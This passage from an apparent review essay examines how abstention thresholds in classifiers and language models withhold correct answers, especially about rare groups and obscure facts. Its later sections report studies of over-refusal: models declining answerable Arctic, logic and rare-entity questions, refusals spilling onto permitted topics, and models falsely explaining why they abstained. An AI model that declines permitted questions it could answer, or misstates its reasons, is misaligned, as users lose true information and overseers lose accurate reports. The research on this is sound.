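- On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments the results were mixed, with small rises at some levels of coverage and falls at others.
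- On MultiNLI its accuracy rose slowly. When average coverage dropped to half, the worst group went from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst went from 77% to 95%.

The equation linking selective accuracy to retention and leaks implies that a group that starts out less accurate will usually finish less accurate, even if the threshold treats every group alike. Jones and colleagues therefore needed a benchmark for equal treatment, which they called the group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, it keeps as many correct predictions and as many errors as the real classifier does, but draws them at random from all the correct predictions and all the errors. Every group then has the same retention and the same leak rate. The reference cannot serve as a real abstention rule, because it requires knowing which predictions are right.

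On all five datasets, the real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group, meaning that the ratio of retention to leak rate was lower in that group than overall. This doesn't necessarily mean that the threshold withheld a larger share of the group's correct predictions. For example, if overall retention is 60% and the overall leak rate is 20%, a group with 60% retention and a 30% leak rate falls below the reference, even though the threshold withholds the same share of correct predictions in the group as it does overall.

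If the worst group's margins have the same distribution shape as everyone else's but are lower, then, again under a mild condition, the threshold provably withholds a larger share of that group's correct predictions and lets through a larger share of its errors than it does for other groups. Jones and colleagues report that the CheXpert-device margins approximately fit this description, so the threshold there probably withheld correct findings of fluid more often when the patient had no device.

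Matching the reference is hard for any group that starts with much lower accuracy. Suppose the worst group is wrong four times as often as the others, though still right more than half the time. To match the reference at every threshold, it must have at least four times the density of predictions at zero confidence, which means its errors must have unusually low confidence. In simulations with bell curves, the worst group failed to match the reference in most settings.

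### Converting accuracy into retention

A published accuracy curve can give retention if the group's coverage is also known. The correct predictions that the rule lets through make up a share of the group equal to its coverage times its selective accuracy. Dividing by the share that was correct before abstention gives

group retention = group coverage × selective accuracy / accuracy without abstention.

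For the invented group with an average margin of 0.25, this is 0.332 × 0.682 / 0.599, or 38%.

On CelebA, the worst group's selective accuracy fell below its initial accuracy, so by the formula its retention was lower than its coverage, whatever the coverage was. The threshold withheld a larger share of the group's correct predictions than of its errors. Abstaining at random within the group at the same rate would have kept more of its correct predictions.

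On MultiNLI, retention was 1.15 times coverage for the worst group (75/65) and 1.23 times coverage for the next-worst group (95/77). Jones and colleagues plotted each group's coverage but did not give the numbers. If both groups had 50% coverage, their retention would be similar, at 58% and 62%, but their leak rates would be 36% and 11%. Nearly all the difference in accuracy would then come from errors that passed the threshold. If the worst group had only 40% coverage, its retention would be 46%, and suppression would be a real part of the problem.

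These experiments are strong evidence that thresholds widen gaps in accuracy. The evidence that thresholds suppress correct predictions is weaker, except on CelebA and probably CheXpert-device. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage to future work.

### A test among correct predictions

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) comes closer to measuring suppression directly. It tests three models, without further training, that classify an image by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird". It uses the gap between the two highest class scores as the evidence score and sets a single threshold so that the models answer about 80% of images.

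On Waterbirds, coverage of the least-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage, depending on the model. In the most uneven case, the model classified 82% of all images but only 60% of those in that group.

Lower coverage could simply reflect more errors, so Sahoo and colleagues' comparison of correct predictions alone is more useful. They compared scores for correctly classified birds on their usual background and on the other one. In random pairs with one bird from each group, the bird on its usual background had the higher score 67% to 72% of the time, where equal treatment would give 50%. They did not convert this into retention, but as a rough estimate, if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that retains 80% of the correct predictions on usual backgrounds would retain only about 51% to 59% of those on unusual ones.

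The background appears to cause at least some of this. When Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same bird onto different scenes, changing the type of background moved the score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as using another scene of the same type. The score therefore partly measured how typical the setting was. They caution that artefacts from the pasting limit the conclusions they can draw about causes.

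On these images, switching to the highest class score alone as the evidence score reduced the coverage gap to between 4 and 6 points and raised the error rate among answered images by about 2 points. On NICO++, a collection of everyday objects in six kinds of setting, the same change raised the error rate by about 4 points and narrowed the gap much less. For one of the three models, it did not narrow the gap at all.

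Sahoo and colleagues also compared each score with a deliberately crude alternative, which mixed random numbers into the original score. Randomness narrows coverage gaps because it makes abstention depend less on the image, including its group. For that same model on NICO++, the crude alternative did at least as well at some noise level on both the coverage gap and the error rate. A smaller gap alone therefore does not show that a new evidence score is better.

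Each bird type appeared equally often on land and water backgrounds in the test, so birds on unusual backgrounds were not rare there. The experiment is therefore better evidence about atypical cases than about infrequent ones.

### When rare classes count equally

Research on long-tailed datasets, where a few classes have many examples and many have few, deals with something closer to rarity in the ordinary sense. In *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) defined "tail" classes as those with 20 or fewer training images and called the rest "head" classes. Tail classes account for only 2% of the images in their version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Chow's rule minimises the average loss over all images, and such a small share of the images hardly affects that average.

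They asked which rule would be best if the head and the tail counted equally. Their measure is the average of the two groups' error rates, plus a penalty c for abstaining. Each error rate covers only the images that the system answers, so the weight of an error depends on how many images in its group the system answers. Suppose a system answers 9,000 head images and 200 tail images. One more error raises the tail's error rate by 1/200 but the head's by only 1/9,000, so the tail error matters 45 times as much. If the system declines another 100 tail images, a tail error matters 90 times as much. The best choice of images to reject therefore depends on weights that change with that choice.

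The optimal rule abstains on an image x when

max over y of [η(y) / α(y)] < Σ over y of [(1/α(y) − μ(y)) × η(y)] − c.

Here η(y) is the probability that the image belongs to class y. With two groups, α(y) is twice the share of all images that both belong to y's group and receive an answer. The term μ(y) corrects each group so that those shares stay consistent. The left side is the highest class probability after weighting, and the right side is a threshold that varies by image. Chow's rule compares the unweighted probability with a fixed threshold, so it is generally not optimal for this goal. With only two classes, each in its own group, the optimal rule reduces to a separate fixed threshold for each predicted class.

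The weights also change which class the system picks. Suppose answered head images make up 60% of the data and answered tail images 20%, so that α is 1.2 for the head and 0.4 for the tail. An image has a 70% chance of belonging to one head class and a 30% chance of belonging to one tail class. Dividing these probabilities by α gives 0.58 and 0.75, so if the system answers at all, it picks the tail class, even though that answer is probably wrong. This may make sense for someone surveying rare species who wants to miss as few as possible, but it would be a poor way to decide which factual claims to assert.

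Narasimhan and colleagues approximated the optimal rule by taking probabilities from an ordinary trained model and tuning the weights on separate data. The table gives the area under the curve of error against the share of images rejected, where lower is better. "Equal weight" averages the head and tail errors, and "worst group" uses the higher of the two. The adjusted rule has a separate version for each measure.

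| Dataset | Tail share of images | Equal weight: Chow's rule | Equal weight: adjusted rule | Worst group: Chow's rule | Worst group: adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3% | 0.509 | 0.292 | 0.883 | 0.321 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 0.409 | 0.205 | 0.685 | 0.213 |
| iNaturalist | 12% | 0.131 | 0.108 | 0.162 | 0.113 |

The improvements are large on the first two datasets and modest on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. Chow's rule remained best on ordinary average error, as theory predicts. It also did much better when applied to a model trained to give the head and tail equal weight. On ImageNet, its equal-weight score fell from 0.409 to 0.213, almost as low as the adjusted rule's. Much of the harm to the tail therefore seems to come from the model underrating tail classes rather than from using a single threshold.

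These results do not show whether the adjusted rule retains more correct predictions about rare classes, because Narasimhan and colleagues counted errors only among answered images and did not report coverage for the tail. A system could achieve a low tail error by answering a few easy tail images and declining the rest. Their theorem rules out only the case where a group gets no answers at all, since it assumes that the best rule answers at least some minimum share of each group, however small.

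### Remedies and their limits

If the problem starts with unequal accuracy before abstention, one remedy is to reduce that inequality first. Jones and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a training method that minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. It made the groups' margins, and their accuracies before abstention, much more similar. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference, although small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Groups with similar margins should also be retained at similar rates, so this is the most promising of the remedies for suppression. Its main drawback is that it requires group labels in the training data.

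In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) proposed that the features a model learns should satisfy sufficiency, meaning that once those features are known, the input's group gives no further information about the correct label. They proved that if a score is calibrated within every group, raising the threshold increases accuracy in every group, which rules out the CelebA pattern of lower accuracy at greater confidence.

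To come close to meeting this condition, they trained a separate predictor for each group on shared features and penalised the features whenever a group's own predictor did better than a randomly chosen one. They measured precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and calculated the area between the two groups' precision curves across all levels of coverage.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
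|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, from census data) | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Civil Comments | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

The sufficiency method had the smallest gap on all four datasets, while group DRO produced a larger gap on the X-rays than ordinary training did. On the Adult dataset, where Bu and colleagues had removed all but 50 of one sex's high earners to create an imbalance, the sufficiency method's overall accuracy was lower, with the area under the accuracy curve falling from 0.931 to 0.887. The area rose on the other three datasets.

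Sufficiency gives a score the same meaning in every group, but it does not guarantee equal retention or, once a threshold applies, equal precision. In the earlier worked example, the retention gap remained even though scores had the same meaning in every group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that a single threshold generally leaves precision unequal between groups, even if the scores are the true probabilities.

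Very small groups are also difficult because a few examples leave a wide range of plausible probabilities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds therefore abstain most often on the smallest subgroups. It proposes instead making predictions for these subgroups that are consistent with the larger groups they belong to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every definite prediction. This can work when members of the larger group resemble one another. It would not help much with a claim about what a village council decided, because other councils' decisions are a poor guide to that council's.

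### How far classes can stand in for facts

The same margin arithmetic applies to biographies and bird images, but low scores may have a different cause. In the five datasets of Jones and colleagues, the model had learned a shortcut that led to confident errors on certain groups. A model asked about an obscure village may have no shortcut to follow and just have low confidence. It would then probably make fewer confident errors than on CelebA, but retention would not necessarily be better. A closer parallel to CelebA is a little-known fact that contradicts a strong association, such as a famous person's link to an unexpected place.

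The amount of data differs too. The 56 waterbirds on land share features that a model can learn, and group DRO works by giving such examples more weight. A fact that appears in only one document has no other examples to support it. Giving that document more weight might help a model memorise the fact, but experiments on image classes don't show whether it would.

Guessing also matters more in these classifiers than in open-ended questions. With two possible labels, random guessing is right half the time, so some of the correct predictions that a threshold withholds are lucky guesses, and withholding those loses little. A model that names the right village out of thousands probably has some real information. Withholding the same large share of correct answers could therefore be a greater loss for open-ended questions than for a two-class task.

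Classifiers and chatbots also differ in what happens after they abstain. Sargeant and colleagues describe how a lender may send an applicant with a thin credit history to a loan officer when its model is uncertain. The applicant may wait longer and depend on that officer's judgement, but still gets a decision. A chatbot that abstains may not pass the question to anyone.

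## Which questions language models decline

When a chatbot replies "I don't know", it follows an unwritten abstention rule learned in training. Whatever triggers the reply acts as the rule's evidence score. The model might decline because its answer would probably be wrong, or because it does not recognise the name in the question.

It is hard to tell whether a model is declining questions it would get wrong or questions about unfamiliar subjects, because models make more mistakes about unfamiliar subjects. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions about small villages right if it answered them all. If it declines exactly the questions it would get wrong, it declines 60 and keeps all 40 right answers. Now suppose it instead declines whenever it does not recognise the village, and it recognises the village in 40 of the questions. It still declines 60, but if recognition is unrelated to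 accuracy, it keeps only about 16 of the 40 right answers. Coverage, the share of questions answered, is 40% in both cases, but retention, the share of right answers kept, is 100% in the first and about 40% in the second.

A direct test needs the answers the model would have given to the questions it declined, and a measure of how rare each subject is. Most available experiments have only one of these.

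### Recognising a name

Researchers who study the internal workings of models have proposed that models decline by default. In their account, recognising an entity activates certain features (patterns of internal activity) that suppress this default, so the model answers. An unfamiliar name does not activate those features, so the model declines.

A mechanism like this could fail in two ways. A famous name could lead the model to answer when it lacks the particular fact, as with the question of where George H. W. Bush studied. The model could also decline by default because a name is obscure, even though it learned the fact, perhaps from the only minutes recording a village council's decision. Only the second error suppresses rare truths, and how often it can happen depends on how many such facts models store. The documented failures are mostly of the first kind. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*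 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on entity-recognition circuits whose misfires lead models to make things up.

Their own experiments trace the choice between answering and declining in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible next word a score. Nguyen and colleagues separated the words that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from all the others, and defined a margin:

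Δ = highest score among answering words − highest score among abstaining words.

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On average, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

They then found that about 5% of a typical model's components move the margin. The components that push towards answering tend to act in the earlier layers, while those that push towards declining mostly act late and are often too weak to reverse the accumulated push towards answering. On questions with no available answer, such as a question about a passage that does not contain the information, the margin still favoured answering 27% of the time.

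In this account, the push to answer comes first, whereas in the other, the model declines by default. Both could be right if recognising a name is one of the early steps that push the model towards an answer. However, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether questions had answers, not whether the questions' subjects were familiar.

In the tests of possible remedies, the models leaned towards declining 32% of answerable questions. Strengthening the parts that favour answering, by up to three times, cut this to 21% but raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering from 30% to 42%. Strengthening the other parts had roughly the opposite effect. Much like moving a threshold, these changes reduce one type of error but increase the other.

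A small network trained to read the separate contributions cut wrongful declining from 32% to 12.7% and raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points. If answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, as the published rates suggest, the share of unanswerable questions it let through also fell, from about 30% to 25%. The models therefore contained better information about when to decline than they used. However, the 32% does not measure over-abstention, because a model may decline an answerable question that it would have got wrong.

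### Invented names and rare ones

If an unfamiliar name triggers abstention, a model should treat a rare but real name much like one that nobody has ever used. Jung and Gonen (2026) provide some evidence on this in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They invented 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones, producing medical terms such as "levamisole dermatitis" and events such as the "Polish Amarante municipal election". They kept only those with no exact match in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words and parts of words). Then they asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and what date or place goes with it.

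An abstention rule cannot suppress a true account of something that does not exist, so abstention rates on invented concepts alone are little evidence of whether true claims are lost. Comparing them with rates on real concepts is more useful. Jung and Gonen tested invented concepts alongside about 2,200 rare concepts, each with at most 15 matches in Dolma, and about 2,000 common ones, each with at least 500. They measured abstention rates in 64 settings, made up of eight models, four kinds of question, and separate sets of terms and named entities. Across these settings, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate on rare concepts and at 0.322 with the rate on common ones. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for 57% of the variation for rare concepts and 10% for common ones.

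The wording of the abstentions also fits the recognition account. When models declined questions about common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed and declined only the detail, for example by replying that it had no particular date. Their abstentions on rare concepts were worded more like those on invented ones. This suggests that models often decline questions about rare subjects because they do not recognize the subject.

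A correlation does not show how often models decline, though. Suppose a model declined 80%, 40% and 20% of questions about invented concepts in three settings, and 8%, 4% and 2% of questions about rare ones. The correlation would be a perfect 1, but the model would decline few questions about rare concepts. Jung and Gonen do not tabulate the abstention rates for rare and common concepts, so the size of any gap between them is unclear.

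They also did not grade the answers about real concepts, so we cannot tell whether the withheld answers would have been right. Their definition of abstention includes replies that point out a problem with the question, so a reply saying that a rare but real disease does not exist could count as an abstention even though it is false.

Gemma 3 12B gave substantive answers to 73.3% of the questions about invented concepts, compared with 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the models that were best at declining questions about invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more questions about common ones. A developer who chooses a model because it rarely answers questions about invented concepts may be choosing one that also withholds more true answers. Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3 70B answered questions about invented concepts more often than the 8B version in most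 of the tests.

Declining also doesn't always prevent errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 11 contained false information about something related. For example, one model replied that there was no well-documented "Delta Air train crash", then described a flight delayed by a derailment near Atlanta's airport.

### Removing the right answer

Specialist research is a more natural source of thinly documented facts. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to draft and check 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings from Arctic science. Each question had one right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". In a matched version of each question, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Eight recent models answered each version three times.

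The first two columns below are the published abstention rates. The other two are approximate, calculated from the overall accuracy that Wilcox and colleagues report for each model. That accuracy is the average of the share of right answers when one was available and the share of abstentions when none was. Doubling the overall accuracy and subtracting the abstention share gives the share of right answers.

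| Model | Abstained, right answer on offer | Abstained, right answer removed | Answered correctly, right answer on offer | Accuracy of answers given, right answer on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 31% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 40% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 45% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 56% | 59% |
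| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 57% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% | 52% |

When the correct answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% to 63.0%. Wilcox and colleagues call all of these abstentions false abstentions, or over-abstentions, even if the model would have chosen wrongly, so the table gives only indirect evidence that abstaining loses correct answers.

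ChatGPT Astra answered 37% of the questions and got about 92% of those right, so its abstentions were very probably related to correctness. It still gave far fewer right answers than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost never abstained and got 58% of the questions right. If Astra could have matched that by always answering, it lost about 24 right answers per hundred questions by abstaining, and its retention was about 59%. Some of the lost answers would have been lucky guesses, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time.

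Claude Sonnet 5 gained much less from abstaining. It declined nearly half the questions, but its remaining answers were no more accurate than those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which declined 6.4%. Either Sonnet 5 knew less about the Arctic, or its abstentions were only weakly related to whether it would have answered correctly. The experiment cannot show which, because it did not require Sonnet 5 to answer the questions it had declined.

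Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. After correction for the number of tests, the rise was statistically significant for two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A model that could reliably recall a finding should abstain when that finding is missing from the options. Astra had got 34% of answers right, but its abstention rate rose by only 11 points when the right answers were removed, so most of its correct answers seem to have become wrong ones. This suggests that Astra often picked the most plausible option without reliably recalling the finding.

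The experiment's main weakness is that it has no comparison with common topics. Astra might also decline 60% of equally hard questions about the human heart, in which case the Arctic topic would not explain its abstentions. Wilcox and colleagues did not measure how often the findings appeared in training data either. No specialist reviewed the questions, and abstaining may have been the best response to any faulty ones.

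### Taking away the option to decline

Those experiments don't show what the model would have answered if it hadn't declined. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by also testing models without the option to decline. Three models had to decide whether the conclusions of logic problems were true or false, first with only those two options and then with "Unknown" as a third. Half the conclusions were true and half were false, so "Unknown" was never correct.

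With the option available, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and their share of correct answers fell by 19.8 percentage points. The table shows results for both problem sets, FLD (computer-generated formal logic) and FOLIO (logic in everyday language). Retention here is the share correct with the option divided by the share correct without it. It is a rough estimate because the two shares come from separate runs.

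| Problems and model | Correct without "Unknown" | Declined with "Unknown" | Correct with "Unknown" | Approximate retention | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 42.4% | 53.0% | 68% | 92% |
| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 69.4% | 23.2% | 37% | 76% |
| FLD, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 38.6% | 54.1% | 71% | 88% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 19.4% | 75.4% | 87% | 94% |
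| FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 22.2% | 72.0% | 86% | 93% |
| FOLIO, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 15.4% | 79.2% | 90% | 94% |

Ling and colleagues then took the problems that the models had declined and presented them again without "Unknown". The models got 66.1% right, where guessing would give 50%. To separate knowledge from luck, suppose that a model can solve a share α of the declined problems and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is

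α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.661,

which gives α = 0.32. On this estimate, about a third of the abstentions withheld an answer that the model could work out.

Results vary widely around the average. GPT-5.4-nano declined 69.4% of the FLD problems and got only 52.5% of them right when it had to answer, so by the same formula it could solve about 5% of them. Its retention was only 37%, but nearly all the correct answers it lost were lucky guesses. At the other extreme, one model answered 83.4% of its declined problems correctly on one problem set, which implies that it could solve two-thirds of them.

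When Ling and colleagues replaced the word "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the meaningless word almost as often, and one model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When asked why they had abstained, the models answered in at least 94.6% of cases that the problem had no definite answer, although it did. A developer should therefore not rely on a model's own explanation to judge whether an abstention was justified.

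However, the models were not choosing "Unknown" blindly, since they chose it 85.1% of the time on a separate set of problems with no definite answer. An answer with a 66% chance of being right also falls below the 0.8 threshold in the earlier example of Chow's rule, so declining such problems makes sense if mistakes are harmful enough. But the prompt did not state any penalty for mistakes.

These problems contain all the information needed to solve them, so solving them doesn't require recognising an obscure name. The experiment shows that models can decline questions they could answer even when the subject is not rare, but it cannot show whether they do so more often when it is. The effect also depends on the format. On four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects, the same three models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. In the Gemma family, training to follow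 instructions came with a large increase in abstention in the small models but little increase in the two largest.

### Models that hardly ever decline

Some leading models have almost never declined to answer obscure questions, which leaves little room for abstention to suppress true claims. For the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a team at BAAI, a Beijing research institute, wrote short questions about little-documented facts from their own fields, such as how many Premier League goals the footballer Jihai Sun scored. They selected 39 and put each to the models four times.

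| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6% | 16.7% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 59.6% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning | 60.3% | 7.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 64.1% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning | 64.7% | 26.3% | 9.0% |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question, so their retention and leak rates were both 100%. This is good evidence that not all language models decline questions about obscure subjects. It is weaker evidence about very rare facts, because the models got more than 80% of the questions right, so most of the questions were evidently not hard for them. To include a question, BAAI required only that at least one model had answered it wrong in an earlier trial. Both models also date from 2025, and abstention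 varies widely among newer models in the Arctic results.

GPT-5-mini's results suggest that abstention removed many wrong answers and few right ones. Between minimal and low reasoning, its abstention rate rose from 5.1% to 32.7%, but its share of right answers did not fall, so nearly all the answers it stopped giving were wrong. At high reasoning it abstained far less than at low reasoning, and roughly one in five of the extra answers it gave was right. However, the amount of reasoning can also change what a model recalls, and with 39 questions, a few answers either way would alter these figures.

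The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, described earlier, fits this pattern. GPT-5-mini lost about a quarter of its potential right answers by abstaining, but it declined so many questions that only about 9% of its abstentions withheld a right answer. This is lower than the 32% in the logic problems, partly because SimpleQA's questions are harder and open-ended. These two measures of over-abstention can give different impressions. The quarter is more relevant to how many truths users never receive, and the 9% to whether a particular abstention can be trusted.

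*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) reports no considerable correlation between how often a concept appears in training data and how often models declined questions about it. This is only weak evidence against the recognition account, because the researchers had instructed or trained the models to refuse a named, harmless topic, such as rivers. The experiment therefore measured how reliably the models refused a banned topic.

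Vasisht and colleagues also found that when the banned topic was narrow, refusals spilled over more onto related topics that the models should still have discussed. The spillover varied greatly with the model and the method. Mistral 7B, given a simple instruction, answered only 49% of the questions about neighbouring and broader topics, while GPT-4o answered 95%. A developer's instruction to decline questions about one poorly documented subject could therefore also suppress well-supported claims about related ones.

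### Popularity and abstention in the same test

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 models and records which subjects they decline and how well known those subjects are. Its software picks an entity from a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them) and prompts the model for a short overview that includes three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. The software estimates how well known the entity is from seven statistics, including page views and the number of sources for its facts. A language model then identifies abstentions, and the software grades the other replies.

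The benchmark's scoring can itself encourage models to decline questions about rare subjects. A reply earns one point for each of the three facts it gets right, or nothing if it describes the wrong entity. An abstention earns one point. Before any adjustment for difficulty, a model therefore scores better by declining when it would get fewer than one fact right on average. If it would average 0.8 correct facts per person for a group of obscure people, declining every question raises its score from 0.8 to 1 point per question and withholds 80 true facts for every hundred people. For well-known people, about whom it would get two or three facts right, declining would lower its score.

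This may be a reasonable way to discourage models from inventing facts, since those 80 facts would come mixed with many errors. But developers who trained a model to do well on such a test would teach it to withhold facts, mainly about obscure people. Robertson and colleagues grade only the replies that attempt an answer, so their results would not show these lost facts. To find them, researchers would need a second run in which the model had to answer every question, and would then need to count the correct answers separately for well-known and obscure subjects.

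## Whether models lack rare facts or fail to recall them

A model may get a rare fact wrong because it never learned it, or because it learned it but cannot reliably recall it. If a model has no information about what a village council decided, its answer is a guess, and withholding it almost never suppresses a true claim. If the model learned the decision from the council's minutes but recalls it only some of the time, its answer may be right and still score below the threshold.

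Suppose a system asks a model each question ten times and asserts the most frequent answer only if it appears at least eight times. In this invented example, the model recalls a common fact on 95% of attempts and a rare one on 70%, and its wrong answers vary. The right answer is nearly always the most frequent for both facts, but it appears at least eight times in about 99% of cases for the common fact and only 38% for the rare one. How closely real models match these figures depends on which facts they have stored and how reliably they recall them.

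### Facts the model never learned

Kalai and colleagues state the missing-knowledge account mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a pattern. Birthdays are their main example, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. They prove a minimum error rate on such facts for base models, which have been trained only to imitate text.

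A base model's minimum error rate depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The reason comes from a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. If any one of the 1,000 had come last, its subject would have been new only if it was one of those 200, so the chance that the next statement is about someone new is about 20%. A base model that imitates this text will state birthdays for new people about as often as the text does, but it can only guess the dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

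In full, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, m is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18%. With one million examples it is about 8%, because the third term is much larger.

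The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The proof also assumes that each right answer is random and independent of the others. This is less realistic for a council decision than for a birthday, because someone who knows how councils work could guess the decision better than chance.

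The errors in the theorem come from facts that never appeared in training, not from forgetting facts that appeared once (singletons). The number of singletons only indicates how many facts are missing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier version of this work, describes an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data, including singletons, and still makes errors at about the minimum rate. The theorem is therefore consistent with a model storing the council's decision perfectly.

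The minimum also does not apply to a system that can abstain freely. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never errs. Abstaining on missing birthdays loses only the guesses that would have been right by chance, about one in 365.

Controlled simulations support the theorem. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the error rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once in training. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, halved the error rate in some cases but made calibration worse, a trade-off the theorem's δ term allows.

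Models can also lose facts that were in their training data. Badhe and colleagues explain that each appearance of a fact in training adjusts the model a little, so a rare fact causes few adjustments, and later adjustments for common material can overwrite them. Early research on rare facts seemed consistent with this. Kandpal and colleagues' document counts predicted which questions models got right, and Mallen and colleagues (2023) also found that models did poorly on little-known facts. A wrong answer alone can't show whether a model has stored the fact, but researchers usually took such results to mean that models had failed to store rare facts.

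### Stored but hard to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to separate missing knowledge from failed recall. They built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. They collected more than four million answers from 13 models.

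To test whether a model has stored, or "encoded", this fact, they show it the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. The model must either continue the text or answer a question about the missing name. To test recall, they remove the text and ask four questions, two about who the bassist was and two about which band he formed. The model answers each question eight times, and its grade g is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. Then

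- a fact is encoded if g > 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the text;
- a fact is known if g > 0.5 on all four questions without it.

Calderon and colleagues tested recall with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. They tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not get credit for working out the answer from other facts. The table shows results for five of the models as percentages of all facts. The last four columns add up to slightly less than 100% because models occasionally inferred facts they had not encoded.

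| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled | Neither encoded nor recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

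GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking. The smallest model had not encoded 85% of the facts, so missing knowledge better explains its failures.

The gap between popular and obscure subjects also came mostly from recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the obscure ones, a gap of about 21 points. For the leading models, this recall gap often exceeded 25 points.

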